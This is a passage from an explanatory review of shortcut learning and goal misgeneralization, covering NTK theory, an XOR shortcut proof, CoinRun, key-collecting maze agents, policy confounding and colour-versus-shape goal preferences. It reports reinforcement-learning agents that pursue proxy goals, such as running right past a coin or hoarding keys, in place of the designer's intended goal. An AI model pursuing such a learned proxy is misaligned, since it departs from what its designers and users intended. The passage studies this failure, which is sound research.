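In the illustration, the features agree in every example, so many pairs of weights produce identical outputs. A weight of 1 on the strong feature and 0 on the weak one gives a margin of 4, and so does a weight of 0 on the strong feature and 4 on the weak one. Both pairs have the same loss, so the data don't favour either, and gradient descent favours the feature that it learns faster.

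Hermann's features were imperfect, and each was sometimes right when the other was wrong. These disagreements determine how much weight each feature deserves, so a linear model's loss has a single lowest point, at one pair of weights. Amplification affects how quickly gradient descent moves in each direction, but not where that point is. A linear model that trains for long enough ends up close to it.

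The same reasoning does not apply to a deep nonlinear network. One possible reason is that such a network can fit 3,200 training examples in many different ways, so the data still do not determine which features it uses, even when the features are imperfect.

The networks in these experiments minimised squared error. Pezeshki and colleagues had suggested that squared error might avoid gradient starvation, because the starvation in their theorem comes from the way cross-entropy links the learning of different features. Hermann's results show that a preference for available features can exist without cross-entropy. The illustration gives the same 16 to 1 split with squared error, because both weights still share an error signal that disappears once the output reaches its target. Starvation in the strict sense of Pezeshki's theorem is therefore not the only cause of shortcut reliance.

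The CoinRun training levels resemble the illustration more than Hermann's data, because the coin and the end wall always appeared together. The two predicted reward equally well, so a difference in predictiveness could not have led even a linear learner to favor one over the other.

### The kernel account

The most developed theory of these preferences concerns very wide networks. In such a network, each parameter changes so little during training that the output is almost a linear function of the parameters. The course of training then depends on the neural tangent kernel, which measures the similarity of two inputs by how much a training step on one changes the output for the other.

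The kernel divides everything the network could learn into separate patterns, called eigenfunctions, each with a number called its eigenvalue. With squared error, the network's error in a pattern shrinks in proportion to e^(−kt), where t is training time and k is proportional to the eigenvalue. If the two features in the illustration varied independently, a linear network's kernel would give them eigenvalues of 16 and 1. By the time the error in the strong feature had fallen to 1% of its initial size, 75% of the error in the weak feature would remain.

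Hermann and colleagues used the kernel to compare linear networks with networks of rectified linear units (ReLU), a common nonlinear unit that outputs zero for negative inputs. They calculated how sensitive the learned function is to small changes in each feature's availability. A linear network is equally sensitive to both features, whatever their amplification. A ReLU network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger value of

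amplification × μ,

where μ is the number that sets a feature's predictivity. A feature with 85% predictivity has a μ of 1.04, compared with 1.28 for a feature with 90%. According to this formula, the less predictive feature gains the upper hand once its amplification is about 24% greater.

The formula predicts the direction of the bias better than its size. The two sensitivities first differ in the ninth derivative, so the effect is extremely weak for small changes. The proof also applies only to networks with one hidden layer, assumes that the examples of each class lie close together, and replaces the true kernel with an approximation. Hermann's team call a shortcut bias inevitable for such networks, but the proof supports this only under these assumptions.

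In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) extended the account to shortcuts that come from an imbalance in the data. They considered data that fall into clusters, such as waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land, with most examples in clusters where the shortcut gives the right answer. They proved that in a linear network, features associated with bigger clusters have larger eigenvalues, so the network learns them sooner.

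They also showed that such features keep more influence after training has finished. If the cluster centres lie at right angles to one another and at distance 1 from the origin, a cluster with a share π of the data receives a weight of size

π / (σ² + π),

where σ² is the spread of the examples around their centres. With a spread of 1, a cluster with 45% of the data gets a weight of 0.31, and one with 5% gets 0.05. With a spread of 0.01, the weights are 0.98 and 0.83. If there were no spread at all, both would be 1. A rare cluster therefore loses influence mainly when its examples are widely scattered, and theories that assume compact clusters can miss the effect.

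This is compatible with the finding that linear networks are unbiased, because the two studies measure different things. Hermann and colleagues measure bias as departure from the best classifier for the training data. Lim's formula describes the linear function that best fits those data, and that fit gives rare groups less weight. So a linear network can be unbiased in Hermann's sense and still fail on birds in unusual places.

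Lim and colleagues also found that shortcuts can continue to dominate when a penalty such as spectral decoupling keeps the network's margin small. Their experiments included nonlinear networks. In a small image network, the patterns with the largest eigenvalues focused on the spurious parts of pictures, such as a patch in the corner or the scenery behind a bird. In ResNet-18, the shortcut labels matched the patterns that the kernel favours more closely than the correct labels did, even though the shortcut labels were less predictive.

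### A proof without the kernel

The kernel account leaves out feature learning, an important part of deep learning. The idealised kernel stays fixed during training, whereas the units in networks of realistic width become detectors for particular features. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) proved a result for a network that does learn its own features. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units, and ordinary SGD trains both layers on the logistic loss, with fresh examples at each step.

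Each example has d inputs with values of +1 or −1. The correct label is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the first two: it is +1 if they differ and −1 if they are the same. The third input is the shortcut, which equals the label in all but a small share of the examples. The remaining inputs are noise.

XOR is hard to learn because neither of its inputs alone, such as the first being +1, tells you anything about the label. The third input, the shortcut, is correlated with the label by itself, so it affects the network's weights from the beginning. LaBonte and Muthukumar showed that both features at first grow by about the same percentage per step, but the shortcut also gets a steady push that is roughly √d times as large as the corresponding push towards XOR, where d is the number of inputs. With 10,000 inputs, that is a factor of about 100.

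The shortcut soon determines nearly every answer. The shortcut feature then grows more slowly because most examples have a large margin, and the signal that would strengthen the XOR feature becomes exponentially small. Even after the network has seen enough examples to have learned XOR if there were no shortcut, it still relies on the shortcut. As d increases, the network's accuracy tends to 100% on ordinary examples and to 0% on the exceptions.

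The theorem requires the share of exceptions to shrink faster than 1/log d as the number of inputs, d, grows. LaBonte and Muthukumar used simulations and a simplified calculation for a single unit to examine what happens if the share stays fixed. If 10% of the examples are exceptions, the shortcut grows until the network gives the wrong answer a probability of 10% on ordinary examples and 90% on exceptions. It then stops growing because the two groups' opposing effects on it cancel out (0.9 × 0.1 = 0.1 × 0.9).

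Both groups of examples still push the XOR feature in the same direction, because XOR gives the right answer for all of them. In the simplified calculation, that feature keeps growing and eventually overtakes the shortcut. When 1% of the examples are exceptions instead of 10%, it grows less than a quarter as fast. The simulations gave broadly similar results. With enough exceptions, some units learned to detect XOR, while others kept following the shortcut. There is no full proof for this case yet.

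The comparison with a tie also doesn't fully fit the XOR result, because there the data contain evidence against the shortcut and the true rule would achieve a lower loss. SGD can still take so long to use that evidence that training ends first.

### When a saturated shortcut helps

The same loss of signal can help a network learn the true rule. In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to classify the sum of five whole numbers, each from 0 to 19, as odd or even. The shortcut was to check whether the largest number was odd or even, and they varied the share of training examples in which this gave the right answer.

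A run counted as successful if, at some recorded point in training, the network correctly classified all 2,048 test examples in which the shortcut gave the wrong answer. Each setting had 30 runs with different random seeds.

| Training examples where the shortcut is right | Successful runs, one layer with one attention head | Successful runs, two layers with two attention heads |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 0 |
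| 70% | 2 | 13 |
| 90% | 0 | 23 |

For the larger network, a strong shortcut in the training data made success much more likely. Chou and Hoang explain this by "shortcut saturation". Once the network has mastered the shortcut, it classifies the ordinary examples, where the shortcut works, correctly and confidently, so they produce almost no gradient. It still misclassifies the exceptions, which produce a large gradient. When the shortcut was right in 90% of cases, the gradient from the exceptions at the end of training was on average about 17 times as large as the gradient from the ordinary examples. They suggest that this lets a network with enough capacity reorganise itself around the true rule.

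But a large gradient from the exceptions is not enough. In the one-layer network the ratio was nearly 9, yet no run succeeded. That ratio is also what one would expect if training had stalled. If it compares average examples from the two groups, a group with a ninth as many examples needs a gradient nine times as large per example to balance the other, as in LaBonte and Muthukumar's calculation. The larger network seems to have had enough capacity for a solution that fit both groups. In successful runs, its attention moved away from the largest number, while in most failed runs it stayed there. These are correlations, and Chou and Hoang did not intervene on the gradients to test their explanation.

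In the 50% row, the shortcut carries no information, so it can't have misled the larger network, which still failed at plain odd-or-even sums. The imbalance may have helped mainly by making a hard rule easier to start learning. When Chou and Hoang used smaller numbers, which made the task easier, the two-layer, two-head network succeeded in all ten runs even at 50%.

Imbalance had an effect in all four main tasks, but a second layer did not help in every one. In a harder task based on remainders after division by 3, one single-layer setting succeeded in 50% of runs, more than any two-layer network. With stronger weight decay, 21 of the 30 larger networks solved the task at 90%, but 15 of those later lost the solution.

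Saturation can therefore help only if the training data contain exceptions to the shortcut and the network can represent the true rule, either alongside the shortcut or in place of it. If the shortcut is right in every example, the network has no errors left to learn from.

### From labels to rewards

Almost all of this evidence comes from supervised learning, in which each example comes with the correct answer. Part of the mechanism carries over to reinforcement learning by calculation alone. Suppose an agent sees the two features from the illustration, chooses between two actions, and receives a reward of 1 for the right one. If it chooses correctly with probability p, the average policy-gradient update to each weight is

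learning rate × p(1 − p) × feature × label.

This has the same form as before, with p(1 − p) in place of the error signal. Starting from zero, the weights again grow in the ratio 4 to 1, so the strong feature supplies 16/17 of the output. As the margin rises from 0 to 4, p(1 − p) falls from 0.25 to 0.018.

The argument is an inference when applied to an agent that makes many decisions in an episode and uses a deep network. It fits CoinRun well, because once an agent reliably reaches the right-hand end, its advantages shrink towards zero, leaving almost no training signal about the coin. Hermann's results with circles and squares also support the idea that the critic relied more on the end wall than on the coin because of the wall's size. But none of the CoinRun experiments varied the size of the coin or the wall, though researchers have since varied how conspicuous features are for agents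 in mazes.

Exceptions to the correlation may help much less in reinforcement learning than in supervised learning. A supervised network that is confidently wrong gets a strong correction because the label gives the right answer. At a margin of −4, its error signal is 0.98. A reinforcement learning agent is rewarded only if it chooses the right action, and at the same margin it does so less than 2% of the time. Its average signal is 0.018, about 55 times smaller. A mouse that has learned to head for the corner would learn little from a maze with the cheese elsewhere unless it sometimes reached the cheese by chance.

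Elliott's mouse shows that an agent can still get past the shortcut. It first learned to seek the corner and later learned to seek the cheese, the same order as in LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations where exceptions to the shortcut were common. But exceptions were also common in the mouse's room, and the room was open, so the mouse could easily stumble on the cheese.

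## Proxies that arise from reinforcement learning itself

Reinforcement learning differs from training on a fixed set of labelled examples in two ways that can lead to proxies. The agent may get feedback at only a few steps of an episode, so it may put too much weight on something it often does on the way to the reward. Its own behaviour also determines which situations it learns from, so its habits may create correlations that nobody put into the environment.

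### Keys and chests

Langosco and colleagues adapted a Procgen game into a maze with keys and chests. The agent picks up any key it touches, and if it touches a chest while carrying a key, the chest opens and one key is used up. Only opening a chest earns a reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests.

The number of keys or chests, whichever is smaller, limits the reward. Suppose a training maze has three keys and six chests, and a test maze has six keys and three chests. The agent can open three chests in either maze. Collecting every key helps in the training maze, where each one opens a chest, but three of the keys in the test maze are useless.

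The trained agent nevertheless took detours to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. With the experiment's discount factor of 0.999, a hundred-step detour reduces the value of that chest's reward by about 10%. Occasionally, the agent left chests closed and spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the collected keys, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen. Perhaps it had rarely seen many keys there in training, because there was usually a chest nearby to use them on, but that is a guess.

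Langosco's team describe the learned goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. An agent that pursued only keys would have done badly in training, because keys earned no reward by themselves. So this agent overvalued an instrumental goal, which is something useful only as a means to the reward. It had not replaced the intended goal with another one, as the mouse in the corner had.

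### Why a step towards the reward may be easier to learn

A reward is sparse if the agent seldom receives it and dense if it receives it often. Langosco and colleagues suggest, tentatively, that the agent learned to collect keys because keys are less sparse than opened chests. Since a key earns no reward, this explanation has to work through the critic. In its simplest form, the advantage of a move is

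reward + γ × (critic's estimate after the move) − (critic's estimate before it).

Suppose opening a chest earns a reward of 1, and picking up a key earns nothing but raises the critic's estimate of future reward from 1.5 to 2.3. With a discount factor of 0.999, the advantage of the move that reached the key is 0 + 0.999 × 2.3 − 1.5, or about 0.8. Training therefore makes that move more probable, even if the agent opens the chest much later.

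In psychology, a secondary reward is something that becomes rewarding because it predicts another reward. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010) compares it to the estimates that a critic learns. In animals, a secondary reward loses its effect unless it keeps leading to the reward it predicts. The critic's estimate for a surplus key would presumably also fall if training continued in the test mazes, but Langosco's team tested the agent without further training.

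Density probably explains little here. An agent needs one key for each chest, so in a successful training episode it picks up keys about as often as it opens chests. Keys do come earlier, and a clumsy agent may find a key without then finding a chest, though chests were plentiful. A simpler explanation is that "collect every key" was never wrong in training. To stop at the right number, the agent would have to compare the keys it holds with the chests that remain, which is a more complex rule. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because it did not vary how often the agent found keys while keeping everything else the same.

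### When a proxy earns more of the true reward

Langosco and colleagues also cite an argument from Singh's team that a learner with limited abilities can earn more of the true reward by pursuing something else. They illustrate this with evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants but produced humans who care more about food and love.

Singh and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated bird that eats worms. The bird lives on a three-by-three grid with three dead-end corridors. There is always one worm, at the end of a corridor, and the bird can see it only from the same square. When the bird eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird plans its moves using a model of the world that it learns from experience, but the model's predictions are based only on what the bird currently sees. The model therefore predicts food where the bird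 has eaten before, even though a new worm never appears in the same place as the last.

The experimenters then searched for the reward function that made the bird eat the most worms. Each candidate combined a reward for eating with a bonus of 1 − 1/c for each action, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took that action in the same situation. The bonus is zero if the bird last took the action one step ago and 0.9 if it last took it ten steps ago. The table gives the average number of worms eaten over 200 runs of 10,000 steps.

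| What the bird is rewarded for | Weight on eating | Weight on novelty | Worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.09 |
| Nothing, so it moves at random | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| The best combination found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

A bird rewarded only for eating got stuck, usually after one worm. The best reward was mostly for novelty, which made the bird search the corridors systematically.

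A proxy can also be too strong. In another experiment, Singh's team put food in two boxes that the agent had to open, and tried 54,000 reward functions. The best one gave some reward for opening boxes as well as for eating. Others made the agent keep both boxes open even more of the time, but it did not take the time to eat.

How much a proxy helps depends on the learner's limits. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, let the bird see the whole grid but restricted how many steps ahead it could plan. From the worst position, it had to look eight steps ahead to foresee a meal. At intermediate planning depths, adding the novelty reward helped greatly, sometimes as much as planning two steps further. Once the bird could plan eight steps ahead, no other reward could work better than the true one. When they hid the worm again, the bird with the best proxy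 reward ate 0.0745 worms per step, while one that remembered which corridors it had checked ate 0.1153.

These experiments show that a designer can sometimes get better results from a limited agent by rewarding a proxy. In goal misgeneralization, however, the agent receives the true reward throughout training and still learns to pursue the proxy. The argument applies there only if training, like the experimenters' search, finds and keeps a policy that acts as if it had been given the proxy reward. This is plausible, because training favours policies that earn more reward, but neither paper tests it.

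The argument also does not cover every proxy. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits would gain nothing from a reward other than the true one. If they are right, this reason for learning proxies would weaken as agents became more capable. But a CoinRun agent that runs right could keep that proxy without gaining from it, because it loses nothing in training by running right, even if its abilities are unlimited.

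### Policy confounding

In the CoinRun and maze experiments, the experimenters created the correlation. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) showed in *Bad Habits* that an agent can also create a spurious correlation by itself, an effect they call policy confounding. Once the agent settles on a route, it keeps meeting the same situations in the same order, so its position or the time elapsed predicts things it would otherwise have to observe or remember.

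Their main example is the Frozen T-Maze. At the start, the agent sees a green or purple signal. It then moves right, to the far end of the maze, where there is a green goal and a purple goal. The agent receives a reward of +1 for reaching the goal that matches the signal, −1 for reaching the other, and −0.1 for every step. The agent always sees its own location but sees the signal only at the start, so its network also receives a record of recent observations.

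At first the agent has to use that record to choose the right goal. Suppose it then starts taking the upper path after a green signal and the lower path after a purple one. If it does so in 60% of episodes, there is a 60% chance that the signal was green when the agent is on the upper path. If it always does so, its location indicates the signal perfectly, and the network can ignore the signal after the first move without losing any reward. Other routes are just as short, and relying on location works only if the agent's two routes do not overlap.

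The formal definition uses the idea of a state representation, written Φ(s), which is the part of situation s that the network takes into account. Here it might be the location alone. A policy π confounds the representation if, for some situation and action,

R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a),

or if the same kind of difference arises in the probabilities of what comes next. The left side is the reward after action a in the situations with that representation that the policy actually visits. The right side considers every situation with that representation, including those the policy never reaches. An agent that follows its usual routes always gets +1 at the green goal. If an experimenter placed it there regardless of the signal, the reward could be +1 or −1.

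Suau's team trained agents with PPO and tested them in a version of the maze with a patch of ice that made them slide from one path to the other. After sliding, an agent that relies only on its location heads for the wrong goal and gets −1 instead of +1. Averaged over ten random seeds, the return on the icy maze rose early in training and then fell as the agents settled on their routes, while the agents continued to do well in the ordinary maze.

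To check the cause, Suau and colleagues switched the signal in the network's record from green to purple and measured how much its choice of action changed at each location. Before training, the choice barely changed anywhere. After 10,000 steps, it changed a lot at the upper right, near the goals. By 30,000 steps this effect had weakened, and by 100,000 it was gone, while the signal's effect at the start of the maze had grown. The agents had therefore learned to use the signal at the end of the maze and later stopped. Shortcuts in a fixed data set are different because the spurious feature is usually predictive from the beginning.

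An agent can also learn to ignore an input it receives at every step. In a game called Diversion, one input indicates whether the agent is in the upper or lower row of a grid. The usual route stays in the upper row, so agents trained with PPO learned to ignore that input. They did badly when a barrier forced them into the lower row.

Suau's team also describe how elapsed time can become a proxy for location. If an agent always starts from the same square and takes the same route, the step number determines where it is. The agent can then choose its moves by step number without looking at its location, even though time is irrelevant to the task. This example is theoretical, but they link it to earlier work in which game-playing agents took cues from the on-screen timer or background clouds.

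If narrow experience causes the problem, broader experience should reduce it. Suau and colleagues tested this with DQN, an algorithm that also trains on stored experience from earlier policies. DQN did well with and without ice when it stored 100,000 steps, but its performance on the ice declined when it stored only the latest 10,000. PPO's performance on the ice stopped declining when the environment replaced a fifth of its actions with random ones. Random actions also helped in Diversion but not in a third game, Key2Door.

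### A new route through the same environment

Suau's team distinguish this failure from failure in a changed environment. In their example, an office robot fetches coffee and makes copies. It normally reaches the coffee machine through a corridor and enters the printer room only to make copies. When someone blocks the corridor, the robot goes through the printer room to fetch coffee and comes back with copies instead.

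The robot could always have taken that route, and the coffee order meant the same thing there as anywhere else. The robot failed because it had learned to treat being in the printer room as an order for copies. Suau and colleagues call the ability it lacked out-of-trajectory generalization. By contrast, a wet floor or an order for a glass of water would change the environment, because the robot has never encountered either.

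The distinction is less sharp in their experiments, since ice and barriers also change the environment. But they added these only to push the agent into situations that were already possible, and even probable, in the original maze. The distinction matters because it affects whether more exploration would help. An agent in the T-Maze could encounter the missing cases by varying its route, but a CoinRun agent would never see a coin in the middle of a level, however thoroughly it explored its training levels.

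### How the advantage function weakens bad habits

PPO uses an action's advantage, which is its Q-value (the expected return after taking the action) minus the return the policy would usually earn. A simpler method could use the Q-value alone. *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) argues that subtracting the usual return makes policy confounding less likely.

His example is a version of Key2Door. The agent starts in a corridor with a key near the left end and a door at the right end. Opening the door gives a reward of 1 if the agent has the key and 0 if it does not, and each step subtracts 0.01. The agent always sees its location and whether it has the key. On the usual route, it has the key whenever it stands beside the door, so it can learn to move right from that position regardless of whether it has the key. In the test, it starts beside the door without the key.

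The table describes an agent beside the door, assuming that the critic's output depends only on location. The Q-value of moving right is always 1 with the key and 0 without it.

| Probability of taking the best action | Probability of having the key | Advantage of moving right with the key | Advantage of moving right without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.832 | 0.305 | −0.695 |
| 0.7 | 0.982 | 0.040 | −0.960 |
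| 0.9 | 0.999 | 0.006 | −0.994 |

As the agent improves, the advantage of the habitual move shrinks almost to zero, while the rare mistake gets a large negative advantage. With Q-values, every habitual move still counts as 1 and the mistake counts as 0, so the mistake itself never discourages moving right. The second column may also explain why random actions did not help in this game. Even an agent that chooses every move by coin toss usually has the key by the time it reaches the door.

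Suau's theorem describes the shrinking in general. For any representation Φ, the advantage equals

(1 − P(s, a | Φ(s))) × (Q(s, a) − Q̃).

P is the share of this situation and action among all combinations with the same representation, and Q̃ is the average Q-value of the others. The first factor approaches zero as one combination comes to dominate. In the example, the combination of having the key and moving right has a share of 0.832 × 0.5, or about 42%, in the first row and about 90% in the last, so the first factor falls from 0.58 to 0.10. The second factor falls by a larger proportion, from about 0.52 to 0.06, because by the last row an agent that steps the wrong way soon corrects itself. The change in frequency, which is the theorem's focus, is therefore only part of the reason the product shrinks.

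It may seem odd that this affects what the agent learns, because subtracting the usual return does not change the average update. Take an agent that has the key and moves right with probability 0.9. Moving right changes its preference for "right" by 0.1 times the weight on that move, and moving left changes it by −0.9 times the weight. The Q-value of moving left is 0.950 and its advantage is −0.044. The average change is

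with Q-values: 0.9 × 0.1 × 1 − 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.950 = 0.0045

with advantages: 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.006 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.044 = 0.0045.

But training uses small batches of experience, and a batch may contain no moves to the left. Each move to the right then adds 0.1 with Q-values but only 0.0006 with advantages. With Q-values, a series of such batches can make "right" overwhelmingly probable beside the door, with or without the key. After that, the agent hardly ever tries anything that would correct the habit. The fading advantage leaves a successful CoinRun agent with almost no signal about the coin, but here it helps an agent retain what it has already learned about the key.

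Suau trained agents with PPO and with REINFORCE, a simpler policy-gradient method, in Key2Door, the Frozen T-Maze and Diversion. Agents trained on advantages did well in both the ordinary and the altered versions of these environments, while those trained on Q-values did badly in the altered ones. In the T-Maze, the agents trained on advantages still used the signal throughout the maze after 100,000 steps. They also kept varying their routes, so their location never became a reliable substitute for the signal. Some of the benefit may therefore come from more varied behaviour rather than the extra weight on rare events.

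This protection is easily lost because most PPO implementations normalise the advantages in each batch. Normalising rescales the advantages to a standard spread, so small ones can become large again. PPO agents with normalised advantages did poorly in the altered Key2Door. Suau thinks normalisation is why the PPO agents in the earlier study failed even though they used advantages.

Using advantages instead of Q-values also matters less when batches are large enough to represent rare events. Larger batches improved training on Q-values in Key2Door and Diversion but had little effect in the T-Maze. The theorem assumes that the Q-values come at least partly from returns the agent collected. If a network that ignores the key estimates them entirely, the theorem no longer holds in this form. Suau does not claim that advantages guarantee an agent will use the right observations, and he draws no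 conclusions about complex environments from three small games that he and his colleagues designed to expose the problem.

### Did either process affect the CoinRun agent?

Policy confounding cannot be the main reason why the CoinRun agent ran past the coin, because the level generator fixed the coin's position whatever the agent did. The advantage function could not have prevented the mistake either, because it can give more weight to rare experiences, but the agent never encountered a coin in a different position during training.

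The agent's habits may still have contributed a little. An agent that always runs right gets little practice at turning back, so it might lose that skill or never acquire it. This is conjecture, because nobody has compared CoinRun agents that took more and less varied routes through the same levels. The agent is unlikely to have used elapsed time as a cue, since its network received only the current frame and could not count steps.

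Density is a more plausible influence, because the agent received a reward at most once per episode but moved right many times. As the critic learned that the end of a level was valuable, progress to the right could have raised its value estimates long before the agent reached the coin. This might have made "move right" easier to learn than "go to the coin", but the experiments did not vary how often the agent received feedback. Image classifiers learn similar shortcuts even though they get feedback on every example, so sparse reward is not needed to explain the CoinRun agent's behavior.

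## Which feature of a target becomes the agent's goal

Simplicity, availability and habit mostly explain a proxy after an agent has revealed it, but a developer would need to predict the proxy before deployment to prevent the failure. Langosco and colleagues created a simple version of this problem in another maze task. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, which appeared at a random place in each maze so that the agent could not learn to go to a fixed position instead. They then replaced the line with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, so the agent had to choose between the familiar colour and the familiar shape.

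The agent was trained with a reward for reaching a yellow line. When tested with a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem 89% of the time (n = 102), not counting cases where it had to pass through the red line to get there. Nothing in training indicated whether color or shape mattered, so the choice came from the agent's inductive bias. Whether it was a mistake depends on what the designer wanted.

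### A preference for one colour channel

In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) investigated where the preference came from and first found a flaw in the original test. The game shrinks each picture from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before the agent receives it, which can make small objects vanish. In a sample of 100 levels, line objects were invisible about half the time and gems about a fifth of the time. The agent may often have gone to the gem because it could not see the line.

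The researchers built a simpler version with five-by-five mazes, objects redrawn in pure colours, and no dead ends, so the agent could always reach either object without crossing the other. A training run took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, which let them train more than 1,000 agents. The first agent again preferred the yellow gem to the red line.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek then trained 100 agents in the same way, changing only the random seed. Most strongly preferred the gem to a red line, but several had no preference and were just as good at getting through the maze. When the line was green instead, many agents preferred it and others still chose the gem. A general preference for colour over shape would not explain why changing the line from red to green had this effect, because neither line is yellow.

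The likely explanation is that the network receives the picture as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Pure yellow is full red plus full green, so a network can find a yellow line using either grid alone. If the background is black, a red line is invisible in the green grid, so an agent that relies on that grid goes to the yellow gem. A green line looks exactly the same in that grid as the yellow line did in training, and the gem is just as bright but has an unfamiliar shape, so the agent should go to the line. An agent that relies on the red grid should make the opposite choice in both tests.

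To check this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents in mazes with black backgrounds and gave them a choice between a green line and a red line. The agents split roughly evenly between the two, and many had no strong preference. An agent's preference for the green line over the red one accounted for 56% of the variation in its preference for the yellow gem over the red line. The apparent preference for colour over shape was therefore largely an arbitrary choice of input channel, which could change with the seed.

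This explanation is incomplete. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the gem, so it had probably learned something about shape as well. A more serious problem arose with 100 agents trained to reach a red line on a black background. Only the red grid shows that line, and a yellow line looks identical in that grid, so these agents should have preferred a yellow line to a red gem. About half went for the gem instead, which Ramanauskas and Şimşek say they cannot explain.

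Researchers trained 512 agents to reach a white line and looked for unusual ones. Only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. A developer who tested a few agents would probably have missed this behaviour, but the next training run could have produced it by chance.

### Colour and shape in other networks

Image classifiers also tend to favour colour when other features are equally predictive. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, trained networks on simple pictures in which colour, shape, size and orientation each perfectly predicted the label. They then tested the networks on pictures in which these features indicated different labels. A plain feedforward network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer all relied mainly on colour. Repeating the training from ten random starting points changed little.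 Scimeca and colleagues argue that colour has a shorter description than the other features and that colour-based solutions fill more of parameter space, in line with the work of Valle Pérez's team.

An agent trained by reinforcement learning showed the same preference in a three-dimensional world. Hill, Clark and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents*, rewarded an agent for bumping into the object that matched a one-word instruction. It learned eight colour words, eight shape words and some ambiguous words, such as "dax", which always went with a black pencil. When tested with the instruction "dax" and a choice between objects such as a blue pencil and a black fork, it tended to choose the one with the matching colour. It developed a notable preference for shape only when its other training words were 20 shape words and no colour words. Hill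 and colleagues suggest that colour is easier because the pixel values contain it directly, whereas the network has to compute an object's shape.

Other networks favour shape. Young children tend to assume that a new word refers to an object's shape, and *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reports the same bias in convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Hill's team attribute the bias to the photographs rather than the type of network, because ImageNet has many more categories based on shape than on colour. *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks* (2018) also suggests that training data matters, since its simple networks acquired a shape bias from relatively few categories and examples.

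### Coloured shapes in mazes

Brown and Young tested many more combinations of colour and shape. They used four colours and six shapes, which makes 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. The training goals were black, red or blue crosses, pluses, diamonds or rings. Green objects, circles and hollow diamonds appeared only in tests. They trained 298 agents with PPO, some on one goal and others on two goals in succession. For 108 of the agents, the goal was the only object in the maze. The others also had a distractor, a second object that was not the goal.

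They then tested the agents on all 276 pairs and summarised each agent's choices with Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. If objects A and B have scores V_A and V_B, the predicted probability that the agent chooses A over B is

1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400)).

A 400-point lead means the agent should choose A about 91% of the time. The option "neither object" has a fixed score of zero, so a negative score means the agent usually leaves that object alone.

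Brown and Young checked the scores by calculating them from three quarters of an agent's pairs and using them to predict its choices in the rest. The predictions were right for 89.73% of the pairs in which the agent had a clear preference. An agent's choices were therefore consistent enough that one ranking of the objects could predict most of them.

Shape generally influenced these rankings more than colour did, but not for every goal. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, but one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Crosses had the strongest influence of any feature. Black, which was also the wall colour, had very little influence, and agents trained on black goals relied on shape.

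### How an earlier goal affects a later one

An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross learned to value crosses, but still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. Brown and Young found that, across their two-stage agents, a feature that appeared only in the first goal still attracted the agent after training on the second.

If the two goals shared a feature, training on the second goal strengthened the agent's preference for the shared feature and left it with a weaker preference for the new one. For example, an agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross valued red more, but valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross did. This resembles gradient starvation, because an agent that already seeks red objects can find the red cross without learning anything about crosses. The training curves fit this explanation. Average reward often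 dropped when the goal changed, but in some runs it did not, because the new goal had a feature the agent already pursued.

The order of training mattered when two goals shared a feature. The cross shape often had much less influence when it was part of the second goal than when it was part of the first. Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order when the goals shared no features.

### Why the studies disagree about colour and shape

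Brown and Young attribute the strength of shape in their results to the inductive bias of convolutional networks, citing the two papers on shape bias. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the agents that chose the yellow gem also used convolutional networks, as did Hill's agent and one of the classifiers that relied on colour.

Differences in image resolution probably explain more of the disagreement. In the original yellow-line maze, a visible object covered only one to four pixels, so its shape was hard to recognise. Brown and Young drew each square of the maze at 16 by 16 pixels, so an agent could easily tell a cross from a ring. But low resolution cannot be the only reason for the colour preference, because Ramanauskas and Şimşek still found it after making the shapes visible.

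The choice of colours also matters because yellow shares one channel with red and another with green, so the result of a test can depend on which channel an agent uses. Brown and Young's red, blue and green each use a single channel. The yellow-line experiments also compared one pair of shapes, while Brown and Young averaged over several shapes and colours. Even in their mazes, red had more influence than the diamond shape. No experiment has changed these conditions one at a time, so it is unclear how much each contributes.

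To predict whether an agent will pursue colour or shape, we therefore need to know which colours and shapes are involved, how the network receives them, and what the agent learned before.

### What observation alone can predict

A developer might try to avoid these problems by observing the agent closely during training. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculated how much this can reveal in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*. They assume a favourable case in which the observer knows what the agent is trying to maximise and the agent correctly understands the effects of its actions in the training environment.

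In one example, a medical AI chooses between treatments 0 and 1 and tries to produce as many good outcomes as possible. In the training environment, 40% of patients have a certain blood pressure. Treatment 1 always works for these patients, and treatment 0 works for half of them. The AI then has to treat patients who all have this blood pressure because they take a second drug.

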